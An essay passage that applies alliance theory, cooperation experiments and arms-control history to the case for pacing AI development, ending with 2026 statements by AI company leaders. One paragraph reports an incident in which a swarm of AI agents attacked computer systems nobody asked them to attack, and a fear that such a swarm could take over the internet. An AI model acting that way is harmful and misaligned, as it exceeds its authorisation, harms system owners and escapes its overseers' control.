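The model predicts few conflicts between allies when the threat is low, because protectors either demand no authority or don't punish a refusal. It also predicts few when the threat is high, because clients accept the demands as necessary. Conflicts are most likely when the threat is moderate, because the protector has enough reason to demand more authority but the client suspects the threat is a pretext. Li applies this to the Gulf crisis of 2017, in which Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar and made 13 demands, including that it close the broadcaster Al Jazeera and reduce its links with Iran. The Saudi government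 saw Iran as a serious threat, but Qatar, which had economic ties with Iran, did not. Qatar could not tell whether the demands served the common defence or Saudi dominance, and it refused them. By contrast, the Gulf monarchies had all sided with Iraq during the Iran–Iraq War, when Iran was promoting revolution across the region.

### The statistical record

Morrow tested his theory on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. Asymmetric alliances made up 16 of the 42 formed in the nineteenth century and 60 of the 122 formed in the twentieth. In both centuries they lasted longer on average than symmetric ones. Morrow argues that this is because a weak ally provides bases and influence, so a change in its military strength hardly affects the exchange. Allies that exchange military support have to renegotiate when either one's strength changes.

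A later analysis of 207 alliances from 1816 to 1984 also found that trading autonomy for security affected how long alliances lasted, as did domestic politics. Alliances seemed to become more likely to dissolve as they aged, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an agreement will become permanent through habit.

Lake's theory has weaker support. Wig ran the first quantitative test of why some alliances are hierarchical, examining which treaties between pairs of allies from 1815 to 2003 gave the stronger state ways to restrict the weaker one's autonomy. The data contradicted most of the theory's predictions, but a few of its variables together predicted the design of alliances better than more conventional explanations did. Hierarchical treaties were more likely when the stronger state feared being pulled into unwanted wars, when the allies had different political institutions or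 a colonial past, and when they were very unequal in size and power.

Lake reported in 2007 that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less on defence, relative to the size of their economies, than other states. They appear to trade some sovereignty for protection. However, governments that dislike military spending have more reason to look for a protector, which might explain part of the pattern.

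Li tested both parts of the argument about threat on alliances between 1946 and 2001. Li measured threat as the share of world capabilities, such as population, industry and armed forces, held by a state's potential enemies combined. In the main models, armed disputes between allies were most frequent when that share was around 40 per cent. Among pairs that included at least one major power, they peaked at about 19 per cent. The rise and fall in disputes therefore looks more reliable than the exact level of threat at which they peak. Disputes between allies were also rare, occurring in fewer than 3 per cent of the yearly records.

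Li measured concessions by counting how many of 12 kinds, such as foreign bases or a ban on other alliances, each new treaty contained. An increase of ten percentage points in the enemies' share of capabilities was associated with about 14 per cent more concessions. Allies that voted less alike at the United Nations made fewer concessions to each other, which suggests that states are reluctant to give authority to those with different aims even when they face a threat.

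Li also found fewer concessions in more unequal alliances, which conflicts with both Morrow's theory and Wig's result, though Li's and Wig's master's theses cover different periods and count different things. Treaties are an imperfect record of what allies concede. Only 35 of the 648 alliances in Li's data ever revised their treaties, and the Chinese–Soviet treaty of 1950 stayed in force until 1979 although the Soviet Union had withdrawn most of its assistance in the early 1960s. A strong state might also get much of what it wants from a weak one without writing it down.

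### Japan and South Korea

Japan's alliance with the United States only partly fits Morrow's account of allies exchanging autonomy for security. Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war, and under the security treaty of 1960 the United States helps defend Japan and may use bases there. Morrow predicted that an ally whose military strength grows will demand more autonomy, but Miyaoka shows that Japan became a more capable ally without recovering much of what it had conceded. Its military spending, measured in yen, rose in every decade from the 1960s to the 2010s except the 2000s. Its role widened from defending its own territory, under guidelines agreed in 1978, to responding to attacks on other countries, under those of 2015. Yet the area of the American bases hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and over the long term Japan paid more towards the cost of the American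 presence.

Miyaoka suggests three reasons why the United States kept bases in Japan. The alliance took on more missions, the United States feared that it could not easily regain a base it had given up, and the bases also protect Japan, because an attack would probably hit American troops and bring the United States into the war. A base therefore reduces Japan's autonomy but adds to its security, so Japan has less to gain by removing it. A weaker form of the model could also hold if the threats to Japan grew along with its own forces, because American protection would then have remained just as valuable.

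South Korea is a problem for the theory in the opposite way. Park and Chun (2015), in *An alternative to the autonomy-security trade-off model*, argue that since the Cold War South Korea has tried to gain autonomy without losing any security. *Asymmetry of Power and Attention in Alliance Relations* (2016) argues that South Korea, though the weaker ally, can sometimes get its way because the alliance matters more to it, so it pays closer attention than the United States does. South Korea also has conflicting fears that the United States might abandon it or might start a war on South Korean territory. In the three crises between the United States and North Korea covered in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Dilemma*, South Korea coordinated with the United States but also promoted peaceful alternatives, sought international support and offered North Korea inducements to negotiate.

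Research from 2025 describes other ways to limit dependence. *With or without you* (2025) starts from the observation that junior allies willingly trade some autonomy for protection but still want to depend less on their protector. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Kim, 2025) identifies a tactic called demand evasion, in which a client repeatedly avoids answering a burdensome request without provoking punishment. Allies can also find additional partners. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* reports that core American allies have responded to doubts about the United States by moving closer to it while also signing treaties and arms deals with each other. Clients still trade autonomy for security, but those with more partners or more patience can give up less autonomy for the same protection.

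### When states merge

Sometimes states form a common government instead of an alliance. In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker argued that politicians accept a federal bargain to counter an outside military or diplomatic threat, or to prepare for aggression of their own. He considered such a motive necessary for a federation to succeed. It is not sufficient, though, since NATO's members faced a Soviet threat for forty years without merging.

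*Alliances Versus Federations* (1994) addresses this gap with a game-theoretic model. An alliance has to be self-enforcing, meaning its members stay because leaving would make them worse off, while a federation has a higher authority that can make them stay. In the model, states federate only if two conditions hold. First, either no stable set of alliances exists, or the states would do better under an arrangement they cannot keep stable by themselves. Second, the gains have to outweigh the sovereignty each state loses. NATO was stable enough without a common government, so its members had no need to give up more sovereignty.

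The thirteen American states met both conditions fairly well in the 1780s. Their Congress could not levy taxes and had to ask the states for money and soldiers. Britain still held forts on American territory, and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American ships. Each state would have benefited from a common army but had reason to let the others pay for it. The Constitution drafted in 1787 gave a federal government the power to tax and to raise forces itself. Another motive was an armed uprising of indebted farmers in Massachusetts, which had frightened many politicians.

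The political scientist Joseph Parent later described the threat more precisely. He holds that two states unite voluntarily when they face outside threats that are "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared", according to *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union* (Schwartz, 2019). If only one state is in danger, the other has little reason to give up its independence for good, and if the danger will soon pass, neither does.

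Schwartz objects that Parent left out valid cases, including the United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria formed in February 1958. Schwartz traces that union to domestic threats and leaders' personal political interests. Syrian politicians and officers feared a communist takeover, and Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, insisted on a full merger and the dissolution of Syria's political parties. Egyptian officials then gained wide power over Syria, and in September 1961 Syrian officers seized Damascus and ended the union. The case counts against Parent's claim about why unions form, but his conditions may still help explain which ones last. It also illustrates the danger Lake warns about, because Syria handed over its authority with almost no protection against Egypt.

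### When the danger is the parties' own conduct

In all these theories, a state gives up autonomy to one actor in return for protection from another. With advanced AI or engineered pathogens, the danger may come from the parties themselves. Suppose that the programmes of states A and B each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Both states value a one-point reduction at 10 and their own programme at 30. A state that stopped alone would gain 20 and lose 30, so neither stops alone. If both stop, each gains 40 and loses 30.

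The weighted exchange therefore carries over, but it is harder to enforce. A protector can withdraw its troops from a client that stops keeping its side of the bargain, whereas A benefits from B's restraint even if it offers nothing in return. If B stops unconditionally, A gains 20 and keeps its programme. B therefore has to be able to detect whether A has stopped, and credibly threaten to resume its own work if A has not. Suppose B fears catastrophe twice as much as A does. It then values its own restraint at 40 and would stop even if A carried on, so A has no reason to believe the threat. The more worried state has less leverage and may have to offer or withhold something else, such as trade or access to technology.

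This is also a situation where *Alliances Versus Federations* predicts that states might merge, because A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma they can't escape without enforcement. But the second condition still applies, and two rivals that fear each other's rule would lose far more by merging than the American states did. They are more likely to accept an authority that covers only the dangerous activity.

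Johnson's finding applies here with one change. A partner's restraint is worth giving up autonomy for only if it substantially reduces the danger, which it may not do if a third country could soon build the same system.

Suspicion may be a larger obstacle to cooperation on existential risk than it is to alliances, because the danger is harder to measure than an enemy's army. Li's model suggests that demands for control will cause the most conflict when the danger is plausible but still disputed. That describes the risk from AI better than calling it either implausible or undisputed.

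Parent's conditions are also harder to meet. A leader and a laggard don't face a symmetrical danger if the leader expects to control its system and the laggard fears domination. The danger may last indefinitely, but it could appear to have passed once both sides have stopped, and they could then take the limits' success as a reason to drop them. By contrast, an outside enemy usually remains visible even when deterrence works.

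Morrow's results on durability seem to transfer best to unequal partners. A leading state could offer a weaker one protection and a share of the technology's benefits in return for not building its own. South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and later gave up a secret weapons programme, under pressure from the United States, which defended it. Two nearly equal states would instead each agree to limit their own development if the other did the same. If Morrow is right about symmetric alliances, they would have to renegotiate whenever one pulled ahead, which in AI could happen every few months.

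France and West Germany set an encouraging precedent for cooperation between states that fear each other. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing both countries' coal and steel production under a common authority, so that neither could arm for war against the other. They and four other states signed a treaty to do so in 1951. The conditions were unusually favourable, because American power protected both countries and West Germany was still under Allied controls, so joining as an equal increased its autonomy. France gave up control of only two industries and kept its own army.

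## What experiments show about accepting binding rules

Each historical alliance had its own threats, partners and domestic politics, so it is hard to tell which of these made a government give up autonomy. Experimenters can give the same dilemma to many groups and change one condition at a time, but the setting is artificial. The players are usually students or online workers, they play for small sums, and a computer often enforces whatever they agree to.

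### A shared target and a shared loss

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed the collective-risk game to imitate climate negotiations. Six people receive €40 each and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever they have not contributed. If it falls short, they lose it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

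A fair share is €20, so if everyone pays it, each player takes home €20. If nobody contributes, each can expect €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 and €36 when it is 10. At 90 per cent this is a kind of assurance game, but only about half of the groups reached the target. One group in ten reached it at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. The failures at 90 per cent may partly reflect bargaining over who pays. A player would rather contribute €30 than let the group fail, because a certain €10 beats an expected €4. Each player can therefore hold back and hope that somebody else will make up the shortfall.

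Safety cost these players half their money, which isn't worth paying for a selfish player when the risk is below 50 per cent. The failures at 10 per cent therefore don't show that people ignore small risks of disaster. If safety had cost €2 each, it would have been worth paying for at any risk above 5 per cent.

Other researchers have since varied the game. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reran the 90 per cent version and compared it with groups whose members started with unequal sums, from €20 to €60. The poorer members carried a disproportionate share of the effort. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even when they came from different cultures. Genuine free riders ignored the messages,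 but the other players persisted better when the fund fell behind.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players of the original game knew exactly how much the group had to contribute to avoid the loss. Barrett and his fellow economist Astrid Dannenberg (2012) compared a known danger threshold with one that could lie anywhere within a range. Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold, while uncertainty about how much they would lose made little difference.

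A simplified example shows why. Ten players have €50 each. Each can contribute up to €20 to prevent a catastrophe that would destroy the other €30. If everyone knows that €150 prevents it, and the other nine have given €15 each, the tenth saves €30 by giving €15. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between €100 and €200, each euro beyond the first €100 lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth 30 cents to the giver and €3 to the group. This uncertainty turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better to keep the euro, although everyone would end up with €30 if all gave the full amount and only €20 if nobody gave anything.

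*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that several later experiments agree that an uncertain threshold makes catastrophe almost inevitable. Groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing none, so warning people about a dangerous threshold can help even when nobody knows where it is.

This is discouraging for limits on AI, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before its developers lose control of it. Governments could agree on their own limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training one system. But slightly exceeding that limit would not make disaster certain, so developers would need some other reason to comply, such as fear of punishment.

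### Choosing to live under punishment

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people would choose to expose themselves to punishment. They divided 84 participants into seven populations of 12. In each of 30 rounds, every participant first joined one of two groups and then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to a joint project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally within the group, so contributing helped the group but cost the contributor money. The round then ended for one group, while members of the other saw what everybody had contributed and could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target.

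In the first round, 37 per cent of participants chose the group with sanctions, and they earned less than the rest (39 tokens against 44). By the last round, 93 per cent had chosen it. Its members contributed 19 of their 20 tokens on average and earned 51, while the few who remained without sanctions contributed 3 and earned 42.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European cities. In Bologna, Nuremberg, Utrecht, Valencia and Zurich, the results met all the preregistered criteria. In Oxford and Warsaw, the sanctioning group's lead in earnings was not statistically significant, and in Oxford only 64 per cent of participants chose that group in the last round. More than half of the participants in every city chose sanctions from the start, so the initial aversion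 seen in the original experiment did not reappear.

People may therefore accept a constraint once they have seen it work. But this was easier in the game than it would be with extinction risk. Participants could compare the average results of both groups before they chose. Contributions also benefited only the group that made them, so nobody could stay outside the sanctioning group and still share in its wealth. A country can stay outside an agreement that reduces extinction risk and still benefit from the protection.

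### Binding some people while others stay free

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl studied this harder case in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), with 88 participants at the University of Amsterdam. Participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player had 20 points per round, and in the first version every point contributed paid 0.4 points to each of the four players. Before contributing, players said whether they would join an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. The volunteers then learned how many others had volunteered, and the organisation came into force only if every volunteer approved it. Its members shared its cost of 2 points.

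The earnings below assume that outsiders contribute nothing.

| Volunteers | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | How often the volunteers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 3% |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% |

If nobody contributes, everyone earns 20. Three volunteers who cared only about their own earnings would therefore bind themselves, even though the fourth player would earn almost twice as much as they did. The actual volunteers refused more than three quarters of the time. In a second version, each point contributed paid 0.65 points to everyone, and three members could earn about 38 each. Volunteers still rejected 63 per cent of three-member organisations, but approved 91 per cent of those that included all four players.

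Kosfeld and colleagues attribute these refusals to a dislike of unfair outcomes. The refusals may also have been strategic, because the same four people played together repeatedly and a refusal could put pressure on the holdout to join next time. Participants did learn to form complete organisations, and in the last five rounds of the first version they approved 94 per cent of them.

The option to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points in the first version. In the second version, the rise from 12.4 to 14.1 was not statistically significant. Players in the second version who failed to form an organisation contributed 8.5 points, less than groups that never had the option. That difference was only marginally significant, but it suggests that a failed negotiation can reduce the voluntary restraint that existed before it.

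### Votes that protect later players

In these games, the people who pay for protection also benefit from it. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues instead tested whether people would protect strangers who come later and cannot repay them. Each "generation" was a group of five American online workers who shared a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next generation; otherwise, all later generations got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

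When members decided individually, 68 per cent took no more than a fair share of 10. But the first generation left a full pool in only 4 of the 18 games that continued, and no fourth generation received a full pool. One greedy person could empty the pool by taking 20 while the other four took 10, because the total of 60 exceeded the limit.

In another 20 games, each member proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. Every pool survived until chance ended the game. A selfish voter would have proposed 20, so the rule still depended on most people caring somewhat about the next generation, but it let three restrained members overrule two greedy ones. The share proposing 10 or less also rose to 88 per cent, probably because nobody had to fear being the only one to hold back.

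The vote largely failed when it bound only three of the five members, leaving the other two free to take what they liked. In simulations based on participants' actual decisions, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations under the full vote and 1.5 per cent under the partial one. A partial agreement can fail even if its members tolerate outsiders, because the outsiders may cause the disaster. Even under the full vote, support for preserving the pool fell when members had to give up more. Each time the researchers lowered the safe amount by 10 units, the chance that a generation would preserve the pool fell by about 15 percentage points.

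### Liberty and health during COVID-19

During the pandemic, researchers could ask people about limits their governments were actually imposing. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. Early on, an average of 77 per cent said they would sacrifice some of their own rights to protect society's health. The share was above 80 per cent in China, about 61 per cent in the United States and 42 per cent in Japan.

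Within countries, disadvantaged people were less willing. The lowest-income quarter of respondents were 14 percentage points less willing than the highest-income quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. South Koreans who had left North Korea during the Korean War, or whose close relatives had, were also much more reluctant. People whose preferred party was in power were 4 points more willing. People seem to consider both how great the danger is and who will hold the power, as a weak state does when it fears its protector.

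Alsan and colleagues tested in two ways whether fear itself changed people's minds. Using short-term changes in local death rates, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in health worries raised willingness to give up one's own rights by 10.5 percentage points and willingness to suspend democratic procedures by 22.9 points. They also showed randomly chosen respondents how fast the virus could spread and overwhelm hospitals. In this experiment, the same increase in worry raised willingness to give up one's own rights by 16 points, but the information raised worry by only about an eighth of a standard deviation, so the information itself raised willingness by about 2 points. A campaign about a danger that has not yet killed anyone might achieve even less.

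Between the end of March and mid-June 2020, willingness to give up rights fell by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation as cases and worries declined. The relationship between worry and willingness stayed roughly constant, which suggests that willingness fell because people were less afraid, not simply because they had grown tired of the rules. Successful limits on a dangerous technology could lose public support in the same way, even if governments kept the powers they had gained to enforce them.

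### From players to governments and companies

Enforcement is the largest difference between these games and international politics. In the main experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues, participants chose whether to accept a rule but could not break it, because members of an organisation contributed automatically. Nobody could defy the full vote in the experiment by Hauser and colleagues either. Kosfeld and colleagues also ran a version with 52 participants in which members could break the rule but faced certain punishment. These participants learned more slowly but otherwise behaved much like those in the main experiment. States can rarely expect punishment to be certain. Gürerk and colleagues let players decide whether to punish one another, but players could not identify one another from round to round, so someone who was punished could not take revenge on the punisher. A nuclear power would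 know which state had punished it and could retaliate.

The experiments fit companies better in this respect, because a government can bind all the companies in its territory and punish those that disobey. But the binding vote succeeded only because people gave up money for strangers, and directors who answer to shareholders may have less freedom to do that.

The stakes were also tiny. Kosfeld and colleagues' participants earned about €24 on average, and Hauser and colleagues' could earn at most $1.50. Hauser and colleagues cite evidence that people are about as generous online as in laboratories with ten times the stakes, but both sums are far below the value of a strategic weapon or a company's main product. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against extending their findings to places with different cultural traditions, so their replication provides little evidence about an agreement between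 the United States and China. Their participants also had 30 rounds to learn that sanctions were worthwhile, whereas states might not survive the first failure.

Governments also negotiate through representatives. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) describes a version of the collective-risk game in which 18 players form six "countries" of three. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) found that players preferred to elect selfish representatives. These representatives contributed less than their share, and fairer ones made up almost all of the shortfall. Electing a selfish representative can benefit one country, but it would fail if every country did the same.

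The reluctance to accept limits while others stay free seems more likely to carry over to governments. After the United States withdrew in 2001 from the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, Australia's environment minister, Robert Hill, said he did not think it would succeed without the Americans. The volunteers in Amsterdam, by contrast, turned down organisations that would have made them better off. A government may both doubt that an agreement will work and resent being bound while others are not, so an offer that addresses only one of these objections may not be enough.

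## From joint statements to conditional promises

A government that refuses to be bound while its rivals stay free can still make a conditional promise to accept a limit if named others accept it too. Opponents seldom begin with such promises, but usually need someone to write a joint statement first that people in both camps will sign, so that each side learns that the other sees the same danger. Private meetings, conditional offers and official talks may follow, but many attempts stop at the statement.

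### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented an appeal in London that he, Albert Einstein and nine other scholars had signed. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and urged governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes. Russell had sought signatures from both sides of the Cold War, but no scientist from the Soviet Union signed. The signatories did include the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was a Communist; Leopold Infeld, who worked in communist Poland; and the American physicist Percy Bridgman, who had closed his laboratory to visitors from totalitarian states in 1939.

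The signatories admitted that most of them were not neutral between East and West, but they left that dispute aside. They wrote that abolishing war would "demand distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". Two of the eleven signatories attached conditions. Joliot-Curie's was that such limitations had to be "agreed by all and in the interests of all", and the American geneticist Hermann Muller's was that any reduction in armaments had to be balanced.

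The manifesto also called for a conference of scientists. Two years later, 22 of them met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, including seven Americans, three Soviet citizens and one Chinese physicist. They attended as individuals and talked in private, so they could explore ideas without committing their governments to them. The Pugwash meetings became a regular series.

### From Pugwash to the test ban

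The clearest documented link between Pugwash and the test ban of 1963 concerns inspection. An underground nuclear test can look like an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations that would need few human visitors. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number.

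They instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory. The scientists' proposal therefore reached the heads of government but was left out of the treaty. Pugwash also gave Soviet and American experts years of practice in discussing the problem, though nobody can say how much that mattered compared with the Cuban Missile Crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout.

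Conditional promises were more visible. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for a year once talks began, unless the Soviet Union resumed its tests. Britain and the Soviet Union stopped too, and the pause lasted from November 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In June 1963, President Kennedy made a similar promise, announcing that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". Ten days later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline, and in August they signed the test ban with Britain.

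The three states gave up a real freedom, but they could still develop weapons by testing underground, and did. France and China stayed outside the treaty, and both later tested weapons in the atmosphere.

### Why great powers rarely treat a danger as shared

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied the more common outcome in *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023). To "securitize" an issue is to persuade people that it threatens survival and justifies exceptional measures. Macrosecuritization does this for threats to something larger than one nation, such as humanity. Sears argues that great powers have usually failed to take this step, even when prominent people warned them of extinction. He attributes the failure to rivalry, which leads each power to treat the same technology mainly as a question of national security and to worry more about how its rival will use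 it than about the danger to everyone.

One of his cases is the attempt to control atomic energy after the Second World War. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over all dangerous atomic work, and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were operating. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls set up afterwards. Each government made a conditional promise that depended on the other conceding first. The American plan would have preserved the US monopoly during the transition, while the Soviet plan would have ended it before any inspection.

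The test ban is only a partial exception. Fallout harmed each government's own citizens, and stopping it did not require either side to stop competing. Sears's account therefore gives some reason to expect rivals to agree first on limits that are compatible with their rivalry. A limit on the pace of AI development is less compatible, because they are competing over that pace.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

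In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement of about thirty words. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. They wanted the prohibition to last until there was strong public support for developing it and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

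The signatories disagreed about much else. They included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, along with Andrew Yao, an eminent computer scientist in China. So did Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. They agreed on a result without sharing the same reasons for it. For example, a nationalist may fear that a few companies will replace workers, while a priest may object to anyone building a rival to human beings.

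Few of the best-known signatories were in a position to build superintelligence, so signing required little sacrifice. The text sets conditions for ending the ban but, unlike a conditional promise, doesn't say who must accept the ban first. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's plan for AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. The text does leave open who would judge the consensus and how scientists could reach one about a system that nobody may build. But either Bannon or Rice would probably have refused to sign a more precise text.

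The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. Sixty-four per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for this position and did not mention any drawbacks in the question, so the result probably overstates what voters would accept. In a poll the same year by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower AI development. Most respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A politician could cite public opinion in favour of either limits or the race, which makes a limit on both countries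 easier to defend than a limit on only one.

### A letter from inside the companies

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had more to lose. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Their companies compete for customers and staff, but the signatories are not political opponents in the way Rice and Bannon are.

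They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Their reason was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Someone who thinks a slowdown is needed now and someone who only wants the option could both sign this request.

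John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In an assurance game, two companies that both want restraint may race because neither knows what the other wants, and a public letter can correct that. But it can't bind a company, and the employees who commented did so in a personal capacity. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

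### How a conditional promise changes the choice

In the assurance game between states A and B, a state that restrains itself alone gets only 1, so A needs to be more than two-thirds sure that B will restrain itself before it does so unconditionally. Suppose A instead promises to restrain itself only if B does. A gets 6 if B accepts and 3 if B refuses. It would get 5 by racing if B restrained itself and 3 if B raced too, so the promise is at least as good as racing, however little A trusts B.

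Binding conditional promises can even resolve a prisoner's dilemma in which A and B each get 6 if both hold back and 5 if both race, while one that races alone gets 7. If B has bound itself to hold back on condition that A accepts the same limit, A can no longer get 7. It gets 6 if it accepts and 5 if it refuses.

Both results assume that A can see immediately whether B has complied, and can resume without having fallen behind. If A learns of B's refusal a year late, A's payoff may be closer to 1 than to 3. The promise must also specify who else has to join. If it names too few parties, an outsider can cause the disaster, and if it names too many, any one of them can keep it from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would also ban underground tests, can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. Most of the world's states have ratified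 it, but it is still not in force because some of the 44, including the United States, China and India, have not.

AI companies have made looser conditional promises. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI would judge whether the project met the charter's requirement of being "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". In 2025, OpenAI also adopted a condition that could make it less cautious. It said that it might relax its own safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor.

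### What Amodei offered

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of that summer, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

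He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He did not mean that companies should stop training models.

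| Step | What Amodei proposes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company with access like an employee's, check its safety practices and report incidents | Nothing in Anthropic's case, since it committed itself at once |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Other companies' agreement, and government support where the law stands in the way |
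| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones | Those governments' consent, and a way to verify compliance |

Of the three steps, Anthropic therefore committed unconditionally only to the one that lets outsiders see more of what it does. It kept its freedom to decide how fast to develop new models until others agreed to a limit. Outside access is still useful, because rivals can hardly rely on a promise to go slower if nobody independent can look inside the company. Amodei calls it the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing.

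The second step shows why companies may need a government even when they agree. Competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging".

Two competitors responded quickly but made no joint commitment. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk had written "Dario is right", and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had also delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. A version of Astra was publicly available by December, so the delay lasted weeks or months.

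In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. But he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This is also a conditional promise, but it depends on Anthropic's own opinion, so no rival can rely on it or trigger it.

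### Self-interest and the Chinese reply

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race can make the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry's leaders decide how to regulate it. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because he could still favour rules that suit the company.

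Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that a leading company can move others towards better practices because they compete with it for staff and customers. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators before anyone else had to is better evidence than either claim, because Anthropic took on the burden first. But that decision doesn't settle who should set the pace, since a leader gains from a limit that keeps it ahead, as state A did when it wanted to halt while still two years ahead. Amodei recommended coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This may reassure investors and American officials, but it gives a company in second place, or the Chinese government, a reason to refuse.

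China raised a similar objection. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on advanced chip sales, but also said that global pacing would require Chinese cooperation. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

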